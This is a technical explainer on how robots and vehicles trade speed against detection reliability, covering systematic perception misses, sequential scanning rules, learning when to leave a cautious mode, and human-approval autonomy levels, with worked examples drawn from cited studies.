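So far, the frame-count model has treated each frame as a new draw. A systematic miss is different: the detector misses the object in every frame. If a share s of objects are of this kind, and the detector misses each of the others with probability q per frame, the chance of missing an object in all n frames is

miss = s + (1 − s) × qⁿ.

If 2 percent of the objects in the car example cause systematic misses, the overall miss probability is 13.5 percent at 15 m/s, 2.01 percent at 10 m/s and 2.00 percent at 5 m/s. Slowing from 15 to 10 m/s prevents most of the misses, but slowing further to 5 m/s prevents about one more miss per 7,500 encounters.

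Slowing from 10 to 5 m/s still cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. Driving slower also makes late detections more useful. If the software first detects the object 10 metres ahead, a car driving at 15 m/s hits it at 14 m/s, and a car driving at 10 m/s hits it at 7 m/s. At 5 m/s, the car stops with 5 metres to spare.

Real errors often lie between these two extremes. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, point out that detections in neighbouring frames are highly correlated, because they depend mainly on features of the object and its surroundings that hardly change. Their tracker gives each object a hidden property, "detectable" or "not detectable". In one recording, a laser-based detector lost a black car for three frames and then found it again. A standard tracker that treats misses as independent, each with a 5 percent chance,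 would have lowered the probability that the car was still there from 99.9 to 11 percent. With the hidden property, the probability fell only to 87.5 percent.

Correlation also changes what the car gains by slowing down. At 5 m/s, the camera moves only half a metre between frames, so consecutive frames look similar. Suppose the car gets an independent look only once every 2 metres. It then has 5 looks at 15 m/s, 12 at 10 m/s and 17 at 5 m/s. Including the systematic misses, it fails to detect 18, 3.4 and 2.2 percent of objects, respectively. In this case, the second slowdown, from 10 to 5 m/s, improves detection only because the car can use frames from closer to the object, since the extra frames per metre add no independent looks.

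A long series of misses suggests a shared cause. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), tracking software drops a stopped car after nine missed frames in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector had a 30 percent chance of missing each frame, independently of the others, it would miss all 14 about once in 20 million times. Engineers who find such a series in their logs should look for whatever made the car hard to see.

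False alarms can persist too. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a case in which tracking software followed a false object about 25 metres ahead of a car for 39 frames, or 19 seconds. A vehicle that slowed down to check such an object would have collected more frames that seemed to confirm it.

Three kinds of systematic miss matter most for the delivery robot. A clean glass pane may not show up in the image. Glare can saturate the same part of the camera's sensor for the whole approach; fog and low sun cause the same problem on roads. A detector that never learned to recognise a kind of object, such as a hanging cable, may miss it from every distance. In each case the robot needs different information, or a plan that does not depend on seeing the object.

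### A speed limit for a robot that thinks slowly

Ravichandran and colleagues worked out how slowly a robot has to drive if its hazard detector takes seconds to produce a result. Their system, CORE, is for hazards that depend on context. For example, a robot can easily drive around a wet-floor sign, but the floor near it may be slippery. A vision-language model examines the camera image and lists which areas are safe or unsafe. Other software finds those areas in the image and marks them on a map. A safety filter then changes the robot's steering as little as possible to keep it out of the unsafe areas.

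The system behaved correctly in 95 percent of 60 simulated trials, half of which steered the robot towards a hazard. A filter that only avoided physical obstacles behaved correctly in 50 percent, because it stopped none of the unsafe trips. On a real Spot robot, with 30 trials each, the system behaved correctly in 87 percent and the filter in 50 percent.

To derive a speed limit, Ravichandran and colleagues consider the worst case, in which the robot heads straight for an unsafe area 4 metres away. The model takes about 3 seconds per answer, so at 0.35 m/s the robot drives 1.05 metres between observations and completes three before it arrives. The model identified unsafe areas correctly in about 85 percent of test images, and they used a cautious lower bound of 75 percent. If the observations are independent, the model misses the area all three times with probability 0.25³, or 1.6 percent.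 Their full calculation also penalises hazards that the model detects only when the robot is already close. It supports a guarantee that at least 90 percent of trips stay out of unsafe areas.

The guarantee depends heavily on the model's errors being independent from one image to the next. If a model with a 75 percent detection rate has a 25 percent chance of missing any hazard in any image, the robot misses 1.6 percent of hazards after three observations. But if the model always recognises three quarters of hazards and never the rest, the robot misses 25 percent, however slowly it drives. The detection rate for single images is the same in both cases, so engineers can distinguish them only by showing the model the same hazards several times.

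Ravichandran and colleagues recognise this problem, and their theorem lets designers reserve part of the permitted risk for hazards that the model always misses. They describe reserving a third of it, but the calculation in their appendix reserves none. They call the assumption behind this calculation "not conservative" and note that the opposite assumption would guarantee only 75 percent safe trips. The simulated tests fit the 90 percent figure but are too few to confirm it. The robot failed in 2 of the 30 trials with a hazard, which is consistent with a true failure rate from about 1 to 22 percent.

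At least some of the failures were due to chance. In one trial the model missed a clearly visible wet-floor sign that it identified in the other four trials of the same task. When the model failed to identify a hazard in time, its later answers were correct. A slower robot would have had those answers before it reached the hazard.

The assumed 3 seconds also looks optimistic, because the model took 4.4 seconds on average in the paper's own measurements. At that rate the robot gets only two observations in 4 metres, and it would have to slow to 0.3 m/s to get three. It can't make up for this by continuing to look as it gets closer, because the system discards measurements within 3 metres of the robot, where nearby objects block the view. The system also discards measurements beyond 7 metres, where the depth estimates get worse.

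In the same study, the best model depends on the robot's speed. The small version of the model identified 67 percent of unsafe areas and took 2.2 seconds per answer, while the large version identified 85 percent and took 4.1 seconds. At 0.35 m/s, the robot gets five answers from the small model over 4 metres but only two from the large one. If misses are independent, the small model misses 0.4 percent of hazards over that distance and the large one 2.3 percent, so the small model is better. At half that speed, both figures fall below 0.01 percent, and the better model is the one with fewer systematic misses, which may well be the large one. But slower models aren't always more accurate. A third model took 26.6 seconds per answer and identified only 73 percent of unsafe areas.

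### How many measurements are enough?

A robot that drives slowly everywhere wastes time in places where its sensors already have a clear view. In *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, Korchi and Waga (2026) instead let a simulated robot decide before each step whether it needs to scan again. The robot moves on a grid of half-metre cells. Each scan gives a randomly noisy reading for every visible cell, which averages +1 if the cell is occupied and −1 if it is free. The robot may move only when it has enough evidence that every cell it is about to enter for the first time is free.

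The robot checks the evidence after every scan and moves as soon as a cell looks free. This gives an occupied cell many chances to look free by luck, so an ordinary 95 percent test, which is designed for a fixed number of scans, would be wrong more than 5 percent of the time. A rule is "anytime-valid" if its error rate holds no matter when the robot stops scanning.

Korchi and Waga keep a running total E for each cell, adding 2 × reading / σ² after each scan, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. E tends to rise for occupied cells and fall for free ones. For an occupied cell, e^(−E) behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game that starts with one dollar. By Ville's inequality, his chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α, even if he can stop whenever he likes, so he has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars.

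They allow a total error of 5 percent per trip and divide it equally among all N cells on the map, so each cell gets α = 0.05/N. A cell counts as free once

E ≤ −ln(N / 0.05).

For a map of 512 by 512 cells, the threshold is −15.5. With σ = 0.9, the total for a free cell falls by about 2.5 per scan, so the robot needs six or seven scans of that cell to reach the threshold. With σ = 0.6 it needs about three, and with σ = 1.2 about eleven. The robot starts scanning cells before it reaches them, so it has already gathered much of this evidence when it arrives.

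They compared this rule with fixed numbers of scans at each position, on 324 trips across 18 maps:

| Rule | Average scans per trip | Trips with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| One scan per position | 51 | 8.6% |
| Two scans per position | 108 | 1.2% |
| Four scans per position | 224 | 0% |
| Stop when the estimated risk looks low | 55 | 2.8% |
| Anytime-valid rule | 123 | 0% |

The anytime-valid rule used 45 percent fewer scans than taking four at every position. Part of the reduction could have come from the routes the two robots chose, but it was still 43 to 44 percent when both used the same route settings. It ranged from 71 percent with the least noisy sensor to 14 percent with the noisiest. There were no collisions in 324 trips, but by the 3/n rule this shows only that the collision rate is below about 0.9 percent.

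The proof assumes that the noise in each reading is independent, and the rule failed when it was not. Korchi and Waga ran 54 trips in which each cell had a persistent bias that affected all its readings. The robot using the rule completed none of them. In 52 trips it used up its 32 scans at one position without enough evidence to move on, and in the other two it found no route. The robot that took four scans per position completed 30 trips and collided in seven. Getting stuck is better than colliding, but the 5 percent guarantee no longer applies, and a different bias could have had a worse effect. For example, if a glass pane gives the same readings as free space, the robot using the rule classifies it as free after about seven scans at σ = 0.9, as it would an empty cell.

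Even with independent noise, a safety guarantee does not ensure that the robot reaches its destination. With a noisier sensor (σ = 1.5), the robot using the anytime-valid rule had no collisions but got stuck on 14 of 54 trips, while the robot that took four scans at each position completed all 54. The simulation shows how to decide when to scan again, but it leaves out speed, braking and moving obstacles, so it cannot show how fast the robot should drive between scans.

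### Looking from somewhere else

If a systematic miss depends on the angle of view, the robot should change the angle. According to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026), laser scanners detect glass most reliably when they are close to it and the beam hits it almost head-on. A robot driving along a glass wall sees the panes ahead at a shallow angle. Driving more slowly gives it more readings at that angle, but turning to face the wall could produce a reflection the scanner can detect.

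A second viewpoint can also expose a false wall. A wrongly placed glass pane may line up with the camera image from where the robot first mapped it, but as the robot moves, the pane's mapped outline drifts away from the glass in the image. To correct their map, Guo and colleagues measure how much of each pane's outline falls outside the glass that the camera currently detects. Their software deletes the pane at once if that share reaches 55 percent, or after repeated checks if the share is too high and still rising. It also deletes panes that cross floor that later views show to be drivable. These checks apply only to panes that the camera has detected at least once, so a pane it never detects stays off the map.

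Another type of sensor may detect those panes. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (2025) describes earlier systems that combine sensors with different blind spots. In one, a laser scanner detects glass head-on and a camera that measures the polarisation of light detects it at shallow angles. In another, a depth camera finds the window frame and an ultrasonic sensor checks whether there is a pane inside it. For smoke and darkness, Mandaokar and Rinner used radar. Their drone dodged a ball in all 20 indoor tests and all 39 outdoor tests. In separate experiments, the radar located thrown balls about as accurately in smoke as in clear air.

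Driving slowly can make these other sensors more useful, because many of them have a short range. Suppose an ultrasonic sensor detects glass reliably from 0.6 metres. At 1 m/s the delivery robot needs a full metre to stop, so the warning comes too late. At 0.5 m/s it needs only 0.375 metres and stops in time. Slowing down therefore does prevent collisions with panes that the camera always misses, although the camera's miss rate stays the same. At a low enough speed, even touch can serve as a sensor. *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) describes a drone that deliberately touches suspected glass.

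A robot with several such options has to decide which one to use and when it has seen enough. *When to Make a Decision* (da Silva Barros, Kerzel and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to collect every mug in a room. It can see two on a table, but a vase hides part of the view. It can look from the other side of the table, open a cupboard, ask the user whether there are more mugs, or start collecting. The proposed system would choose by weighing how much each action is likely to reduce the uncertainty that matters for the task against the effort and risk involved. The robot would start the task once its confidence passed a threshold.

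No tests of this design have been reported yet. Its weak point is likely to be the confidence estimate. A robot looks behind a vase because it can tell that the vase is blocking its view, but a clean pane of glass looks like open space and gives it no reason to check. The robot therefore needs a warning from another source, such as its failure predictor, a floor plan or a record of earlier misses at that spot. If it has a warning but no sensor that can confirm whether glass is there, it can stop and ask a person, or take another route.

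## How should an agent choose its mode while it is still learning?

When the delivery robot starts work in a new building, it has to choose a speed for each approach before it knows how often its camera will miss a glass door. It may hit a door if it speeds up too early, but it loses time on every trip if it waits until it is nearly certain. Some ways of choosing the speed also keep it cautious permanently.

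### A corridor with two speeds

Suppose a corridor takes 60 seconds in the fast mode and 100 seconds in the cautious mode, and a failure costs 1,000 seconds. The fast mode fails with an unknown probability p. The cautious mode fails with probability p/5, mainly because a slower robot can stop in time after a late detection. The expected times are

fast: 60 + 1,000p,
cautious: 100 + 200p.

They are equal at p = 5 percent, and below that the fast mode is better.

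The designers' prior is Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 10 percent, so the robot starts in the cautious mode, which has an expected time of 120 seconds, compared with 160 at full speed. If we assume, generously, that each slow pass also shows whether the robot would have failed at full speed, the posterior after n clean encounters is Beta(1, 9 + n), with a mean of 1/(10 + n). The robot can switch to full speed after 11 clean encounters if it only needs the mean to be below 5 percent, but after 50 if it needs the 95 percent upper bound to be below 5 percent, because that requires 0.95^(9+n) to be at most 0.05.

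After 11 clean encounters, there is still a 36 percent chance that p is above 5 percent, in which case the robot has switched too early. If p is really 10 percent, the robot will still see 11 clean encounters 31 percent of the time, and will then lose an average of 40 seconds per trip until it has failed often enough to switch back. The robot should still use the mean of p to minimise the expected time of the next trip, because that time depends on p only through its mean. But the result is reliable only if the prior and the figure of 1,000 seconds are, and that figure may be far too low if the robot could injure someone.

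The upper bound protects better against bad luck. With p at 10 percent, the robot would see 50 clean encounters in a row only once in about 200 attempts. But the upper bound requires 39 more slow trips, which add about 12 minutes by the robot's own estimates. That is less time than the robot loses to one failure, but it adds up to 16 hours if the robot has 80 such corridors and keeps a separate count for each. A failure also delays the switch longer under the upper bound. With one failure on record, the mean drops below 5 percent after 31 encounters in total, and the upper bound after 84.

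### Learning from gentle collisions

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) built robots that slow down when uncertain, without separate modes or a switching rule. The robots learned to predict collisions by experiencing them, so the aim was to keep those collisions at low speed.

A neural network receives the current camera image and a planned series of movements. Its raw output f can be any number, and the logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns it into a probability of collision. To measure uncertainty, Kahn and colleagues trained several copies of the network, each on a different random resample of the data, and randomly switched off some of each copy's units whenever it ran. The outputs tend to agree on familiar inputs and to differ on unfamiliar ones. The robot plans with the risk estimate

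risk = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f),

where λ sets the degree of caution. If the mean is −3, the plain estimate is 4.7 percent. With λ = 2, a standard deviation of 0.2 raises it to 6.9 percent, and a standard deviation of 2 raises it to 73 percent. The uncertainty has to go in before the logistic function, which flattens differences near 0 and 1. Outputs of −4 and −10 are far apart, but both become probabilities below 2 percent.

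The planner then minimises

task cost + risk × weight × speed²,

where the task cost grows as the robot falls short of its target speed. Suppose the target is 1.6 metres per second, the weight is 4, and the risk is the same at every speed. At a risk of 6.9 percent, the robot drives at full speed. At 73 percent, it slows to 0.17 metres per second, although the mean output is the same in both cases.

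The robot learns in rounds. At each step, it scores a fixed list of possible movements, carries out the first part of the one with the best score, and plans again. After the round, it labels each stretch of driving by whether a collision followed and retrains the network on the old and new data together.

In simulation, a drone learned to fly past a pillar at a target of 0.5 metres per second, using images of only 16 by 16 pixels. Kahn and colleagues ran each experiment five times per setting, with 20 rounds of 20 flights each time. Without the uncertainty term, the drone got close to its target speed but had fast crashes while learning. Adding the term made crashes fewer and slower, but at high values of λ the drone learned more slowly and never reached the best performance.

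Kahn and colleagues tested whether the drone was safer only because any extra penalty makes it fly slowly, by replacing the uncertainty with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone no safer and worse at its task. A constant of 100 made it much safer but much worse at its task, as expected, because adding 100 to f puts the predicted risk near 100 percent almost whatever the camera sees. Raising the weight on collisions without the uncertainty term didn't reduce crashes. At least in this simple scene, the drone benefited from being more careful where its predictions were uncertain.

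The results on real robots are weaker. A Parrot Bebop 2 drone learned to fly around one obstacle at a target speed of 1.6 metres per second, starting from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. A pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the software counted each takeover as a collision. Over five experiments per setting, the drone had far fewer crashes with λ = 2 than with λ = 0, especially at high speed, but its final performance was worse.

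A one-tenth-scale model car started with no demonstrations and a target speed of 1.2 metres per second, and was allowed to crash at full speed. After about 15 minutes of driving per experiment, it completed almost 70 percent of its runs without a collision, with or without the uncertainty term. With the term, it had 13 percent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second. Each setting had only two experiments, so that difference could be due to chance.

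Kahn and colleagues warn that the method depends on good uncertainty estimates. The robot may crash at speed if the estimates are too low, and it will be "perpetually scared" and never perform well if they are too high. They suspect that overestimates may have held back the real drone. The drone could also have been stuck with a poor strategy because their method includes no deliberate search for better ones.

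### Why a cost-minimising robot may never learn

A robot can become permanently over-cautious even if its estimates are reasonable. Suppose there is also a detour that takes 110 seconds and avoids the glass door.

| Failure probability p | Fast | Cautious | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 s | 102 s | 110 s |
| 5% | 110 s | 110 s | 110 s |
| 10% | 160 s | 120 s | 110 s |
| 20% | 260 s | 140 s | 110 s |

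A robot that starts with an estimate of 10 percent and minimises the expected time of each trip takes the detour. It never encounters the door, so its estimate stays at 10 percent and it keeps taking the detour. If the true figure is 1 percent, it wastes 40 seconds per trip for as long as it works in the building.

The cautious mode is never the best option in this table, so a slow pass is worth making only for what the robot learns from it. Suppose the robot drives slowly until it has had 11 clean encounters, then drives fast. It switches permanently to the detour after its first failure, or after the first slow pass that would have failed at full speed. Under its prior, it has a 45 percent chance of reaching the fast mode. The slow passes add an average of about 35 seconds in total compared with the same number of detours. The expected time saved by driving fast makes up for this by the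 21st trip. The robot should therefore follow this plan if it will use the corridor for months, but take the detour if it leaves tomorrow.

Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. It is the expected loss from the best choice now, minus the expected loss from the best choice after seeing the new evidence. Evidence that cannot change the choice has no value. Here, one clean encounter lowers the estimate to 9.1 percent and one failure raises it to 18 percent, and the detour is best in both cases. Looking only one encounter ahead is therefore misleading, because it gives a single slow pass a value of zero, although a series of them is worthwhile.

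A cheap way around this problem is to act as if uncertain options were better than their averages. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, do this for a robot that chooses between its own controllers and a human operator at the start of each task. Each failure and each demonstration by the operator has a cost in human time. For its own controllers, the robot estimates the cost as

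(estimated failure probability − α × standard deviation) × cost of a failure,

where α sets how much it explores. For the operator it adds the cost of a demonstration. It then picks the cheapest option.

Rigter and colleagues subtract the uncertainty that Kahn and colleagues add. In the corridor example, the prior has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. With α = 1, the robot treats p as about 1 percent, expects the fast mode to take 70 seconds, and drives toward the first glass door at full speed. That may be acceptable if a failure only takes up some of an operator's time, as in Rigter and colleagues' set-up, but not if it breaks the robot or hurts someone. A safer version would subtract the uncertainty only when estimating the cautious mode's time. The robot would then expect the slow corridor to take 102 seconds, less than the detour, and would start collecting evidence at low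 speed.

Two other parts of the method would help the delivery robot. Rigter and colleagues let similar starting situations share their counts, so an outcome at one door could count as, say, half an outcome at a similar door. For a controller still being trained, the robot uses only outcomes from recent tasks. If it stops using that controller, the old outcomes expire, its uncertainty about the controller grows again, and it eventually tries the controller again. The method reduced total human effort in two simulated tasks and one real task.

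### Asking a person as a cautious mode

In the competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues, the modes are levels of autonomy, from manual control through approval and supervision to acting alone. The robot learns from the person's reactions. Its planning state consists of the situation and the level it used last, and in each state it chooses an action and a level for that action. The planner predicts the outcome at each level from how the person is likely to react. An approved action has its usual effects, and a refused one leaves the robot where it is. If the person overrides a supervised action, the robot ends up where the person takes it. The cost of each step combines the costs of the action, the level used and the demands on the person.

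Suppose a person needs 60 seconds to come and open a door, the robot needs 10 seconds to open it by itself, and asking takes 15 seconds. If the person approves with probability a, and otherwise has to open the door, asking costs

15 + 10a + 60(1 − a) = 75 − 50a

seconds on average. This is less than 60 only if a is above 30 percent. A robot that has learned that the person nearly always refuses at this door should stop asking and call for help directly.

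The robot sometimes tries a neighbouring level of autonomy to find out whether it would work better. It only tries levels that its rules allow or a person permits, and it tries a level more often if it expects that level to work well. Basich and colleagues recommend strict initial rules where failures are serious. The right cautious mode also depends on the situation. Their simulated car has to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Before it moves out, it may ask for approval and wait. Once it is in the oncoming lane, waiting is dangerous, so the options are supervised driving or handing over control.

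Basich and colleagues prove that such a system will eventually use the best level everywhere if three conditions hold. The person must be consistent and not change their habits. A series of levels, all acceptable to the person, must lead from the starting level to the best one. The robot must also keep encountering every combination of situation and action. A robot that permanently avoids a door does not meet this last condition, so the proof does not cover the detour problem.

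Their proof also uses the value of information, showing that the value of one more reaction from the person falls to zero as the robot's predictions converge on the person's true behaviour. But a robot should not take a zero as a sign that it has finished learning, because the value of one more observation can also be zero at the start, as the corridor shows.

In simulation, a campus delivery robot that repeated one task asked for approval for 46 percent of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150 it had stopped asking, and it did 87.5 percent of its actions alone and left the rest to a person. It used the best level of autonomy in almost all the situations it could still reach, but in only about 90 percent of all situations, because it had stopped visiting the others. When it got a new random task in each episode, it used the best level in close to 100 percent of all situations by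 episode 450. The first experiment took about 275 reactions from the person and the second about 375. The simulated car reached almost 90 percent with fewer than 60.

"Cheapest" here means cheapest given how the person reacts, and Basich and colleagues point out that the system is only as competent as the person believes it to be. If the delivery robot's supervisor wrongly thinks that it can't handle glass doors and refuses every request, the robot will learn to leave those doors to people, and this would count as success under the theorem. The theorem also gives no protection against a supervisor who trusts the robot too much.

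### When the robot lacks the right distinctions

A person's reactions can look random if they depend on something the robot's model leaves out. Suppose a supervisor approves push doors and refuses pull doors, but the robot's model only records whether a door is open or closed. The robot sees no pattern in the approvals and refusals, so it keeps asking. More feedback won't help, because the model can't represent the difference between push and pull doors.

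*Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2021) describes software that uses this apparent randomness to find features missing from the robot's planning. The software looks for situations where the robot has plenty of feedback but still cannot predict the person's reaction with confidence. It then picks the most promising features that the robot can sense but doesn't yet use for planning, and trains a new predictor of the person's reactions with each. It adopts the best feature if the new predictor is clearly better on data held back from training. For the delivery robot, the software would automatically choose the conditions, such as dusk or a frameless door, for which the robot should keep separate counts.

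The test ran for 200 episodes on a simulated campus, with random tasks. At first, the robot considered only crosswalk traffic and whether doors were open. It correctly added door size, how the door opens, visibility at the crosswalk, and the time of day, which stood in for pedestrian traffic it could not sense. It did this despite decoys, such as door colours that matched door sizes in one building. By the end, it used the most efficient level in nearly all situations and rarely needed new feedback. A robot that kept the original features started out using that level in about 93 percent of situations, because most places had no obstacles, and hardly improved.

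In a small test with a real TurtleBot3, the robot first took the shortest route and needed help with a pull door. On its next route it used a push door but then tried another pull door. After that it took a longer route with only push doors.

The method can find only features the robot can sense, and only if the robot's experience varies enough. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version, in which a simulated robot with one fixed task crossed the same crosswalk every time. The robot never found the missing crosswalk feature because it had no second crosswalk to compare. The simulated person was also unrealistically easy to learn from, since they answered consistently 95 percent of the time and at random otherwise. A real supervisor's mistakes may follow a pattern, such as refusing everything when busy, and the software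 could wrongly treat that pattern as a feature of the building.

### Prices and hard limits

The corridor example counts a failure as 1,000 lost seconds. Under this rule, any failure probability is acceptable if the alternatives are slow enough. If the cautious mode took 400 seconds and there were no detour, a robot that expects to fail on 10 percent of fast trips would still drive fast, because its expected total, including time lost to failures, would be 160 seconds instead of 420. The designers could prevent this with a hard limit, such as forbidding any mode with more than a 2 percent chance of failure per trip, however much time it saves.

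But a robot with a hard limit can be stuck from the start. If the limit applies to the mean estimate, the cautious mode is barely allowed, at 10/5 = 2 percent. If it applies to the 95 percent upper bound, which is 28 percent for p under the prior, the cautious mode comes out at 5.7 percent. The robot then can't use either mode, so it can't collect the encounters that would lower the bound. It needs an option known to be safe, such as the detour or a supervisor, and a way to keep learning while it uses that option.

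*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot such an option, a conservative policy trained beforehand in a simulator or on old data. The robot also has a limit on the total harm it may expect to do per run. Before each action, it adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking that action and then following the conservative policy until the run ends. If the total is below the limit, it takes the action. Otherwise the conservative policy takes over.

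Suppose the budget is 10 units and a car has used 3. The car considers a new, faster line around an obstacle, and estimates that taking that line and then driving conservatively to the finish would use 5 more. The total is 8, so it may try the line. In an unfamiliar spot, a penalty for uncertainty might raise the estimate from 5 to 8. The total would then be 11, which is over budget, so the car would drive conservatively.

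The robot does its riskier practice inside a learned model of the world. Each practice run ends when the conservative policy would take over, and the robot receives the reward it could expect from conservative driving. It therefore learns to depart from the conservative policy only where doing so earns more reward. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where its model is uncertain, because the best policy may not be provably safe at first. A robot that only sought high rewards among the policies already known to be safe might never collect the data needed to show that the best one is safe too. The bonus serves the same purpose as the slow passes through the corridor.

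In five simulated tasks, the method stayed within its budget throughout learning and did at least as well as any other method that also stayed within it. A real remote-controlled race car learned to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five repetitions, it ended up with about twice the reward of the conservative policy it started from, without exceeding its budget.

Unlike Kahn and colleagues, Wendl and colleagues separate safety from performance, so a large reward cannot justify extra harm. Their method needs a fallback, however, and Kahn and colleagues considered it an advantage not to need one. The guarantee holds with high probability if the conservative policy is safe from the start and the model's uncertainty estimates are sound. A delivery robot that hits glass even at half speed does not have such a policy. The budget limits expected harm, so it could in principle allow a rare,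 very bad run. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits for particular situations to future work.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that needs no exploration bonus. The method draws a limited number of possible models of how the robot moves and requires each plan to be safe under all of them. The paper reports safe learning in simulation and on real robots.

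A strict limit need not slow the robot much if every observation is informative. With Korchi and Waga's scanning rule, tightening the permitted collision probability from 10 percent per trip to 1 percent raised the average number of scans in 108 simulated trips from 130 to 144. The evidence needed for each map cell grows with the logarithm of the strictness, so a limit ten times as strict adds a fixed amount of evidence per cell. Korchi and Waga also tried allocating more of the permitted risk to cells near the direct route, which reduced scans by 12 percent on new maps, but the robot completed 206 of 216 trips instead of 208.

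An agent can combine a cost function with hard limits. In the system of Basich and colleagues, the robot minimises cost within hard limits set by the rules on permitted levels. Ravichandran and colleagues derive a maximum speed from their hazard detector's accuracy and response time. That speed could also serve as a hard limit, below which the robot is free to trade time against risk.

### Speed that adapts off-road

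Some newer off-road vehicles adjust their speed continuously, and their designers have tried to avoid the over-caution that Kahn and colleagues described. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) trained a network on about four hours of expert driving. For each patch of ground, the network predicts a safe speed and a range of possible costs, which is wide where the network is uncertain. The planner can use the average cost or concentrate on the worst part of the range. The software shifts the planner gradually towards the worst part when the vehicle is above a set speed, and shifts it back when the vehicle is below another, so that a vehicle making little progress accepts more risk.

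Triest and colleagues tested the system with a full-size all-terrain vehicle on a snowy 1.4-kilometre course. Without the risk adjustment, the vehicle averaged 4.79 metres per second and the safety operator had to intervene twice because of obstacles. With the adjustment, it averaged 4.49 metres per second, had no collisions, and needed one intervention for another reason. It also steered around traffic cones, which were not in its training data, while the version without the adjustment planned a path through them. The counts are small and come from a single course.

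The adjustment helps a vehicle that has stopped in front of harmless tall grass, but it would also make a vehicle that has stopped for a real obstacle accept more and more risk. The delivery robot could use it safely only if something else, such as a bumper or an ultrasonic sensor, set a limit that the adjustment could not override.

*Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) describes a different way to avoid over-caution. The vehicle predicts its own motion and how uncertain that prediction is, and the planner penalises likely contact with obstacles instead of the uncertainty itself. It can therefore drive fast on open ground even when it is very unsure how it will slide, but it slows down near trees or where tall vegetation hides the ground. With this approach, the delivery robot would slow down for an unfamiliar shape straight ahead but not for an unfamiliar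 poster on a side wall.

All these methods require knowing which speeds are safer, and slower is not always safer. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) points out that on some terrain a moderate speed is hazardous while a higher or lower one may be safe. Halving a vehicle's speed before a narrow ditch, for example, could make the crossing more dangerous. For each patch of ground, the paper's system learns a curve relating speed to how well the vehicle can cross. Real driving data rarely cover every speed on every kind of ground, so the curve has a fixed bell shape that the software can fit from a few examples.

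## Does safe operation in the cautious mode show that the fast mode is safe?

Safe driving in the cautious mode is only weak evidence that the fast mode is safe, because errors that would cause a failure at full speed can be harmless at low speed. In the corridor example, every slow pass also revealed whether the robot would have failed at full speed. If the robot records only that it got through, it learns much less. Even if its engineers know that the fast mode fails exactly five times as often as the slow mode, the robot needs about 55 slow passes without a failure, instead of 11, to bring its mean estimate of the fast mode's failure rate below 5 percent.

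Engineers rarely know how many times more often the fast mode fails than the slow mode. Suppose the robot has passed 300 doors slowly without a failure, so its failure probability in the slow mode is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the fast mode fails at most five times as often, its failure probability is below 5 percent. If it may fail up to 20 times as often, the bound is 20 percent. If engineers can't put a limit on this ratio, the 300 slow passes don't bound the fast mode's failure probability.

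The collision rate can be much higher at full speed than at half speed. The ultrasonic sensor, which has a range of 0.6 metres, stops the robot in time only at half speed. If this sensor detects every pane and the camera misses 4 percent of them, the robot never hits a door at half speed but hits about one in 25 at full speed. Even 3,000 passes at half speed without a collision would not reveal the collision rate at full speed.

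### Doors the robot avoids

Caution can also keep the robot away from the hardest places, so it collects no data there. Suppose a building has 80 glass doors, and the planner detours around the 20 that the failure predictor flags. The camera misses 1 percent of encounters at the other 60 doors and would miss 10 percent at the flagged ones. The logged miss rate will be about 1 percent however long the robot drives. If the robot later takes the direct routes and meets all 80 doors equally often, the miss rate will be 3.25 percent.

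A single count for all conditions hides this problem. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) gives an invented example with five kinds of road conditions. The engineers expect 10 percent of miles to fall in the worst condition. Five cars then drive 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in the worst condition. The estimated accident probability falls in a model that pools all the miles, but in a model with separate counts for each condition, the average rises from about 0.23 to 0.25 percent per mile. The accident-free miles lower the estimate for each condition, but the average still rises because the worst condition now seems to make up 23 percent of driving.

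That increase is justified only if the test miles are a fair sample of future driving, which they would not be if the engineers had deliberately sent the cars to hard roads. The delivery robot's log is skewed the other way, because the robot chooses easy routes when it can. Its engineers should therefore take the failure probabilities from the log, but use the floor plan and the delivery schedule to work out how often the robot will meet each kind of door in the fast mode. They have to send the robot to the doors it has avoided, either slowly or under supervision, to learn how often it fails there.

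### What slow logs reveal about higher speeds

If the log includes the distance at which the camera first detected each door, engineers can use the slow passes to check whether the robot would have had the 1 metre it needs to stop from full speed. Suppose the camera detected the door from more than a metre away in 291 of the 300 slow passes. In the other nine, it detected the door later, or only the ultrasonic sensor did. All nine were clean passes at half speed, but at full speed the robot would have hit the door. The engineers can then estimate the fast mode's failure probability at 3 percent, with an interval of about 1.4 to 5.6 percent, without assuming a ratio.

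This estimate is probably too low, because at half speed the camera takes twice as many frames per metre. Engineers can correct for that by replaying the log with every second frame removed and the braking point moved from 0.375 metres to 1 metre. If the camera detects four more doors too late in the replay, the estimate rises to 13 in 300, or 4.3 percent. Engineers can replay each approach twice, once with the odd frames and once with the even frames, but the two replays still count as one encounter.

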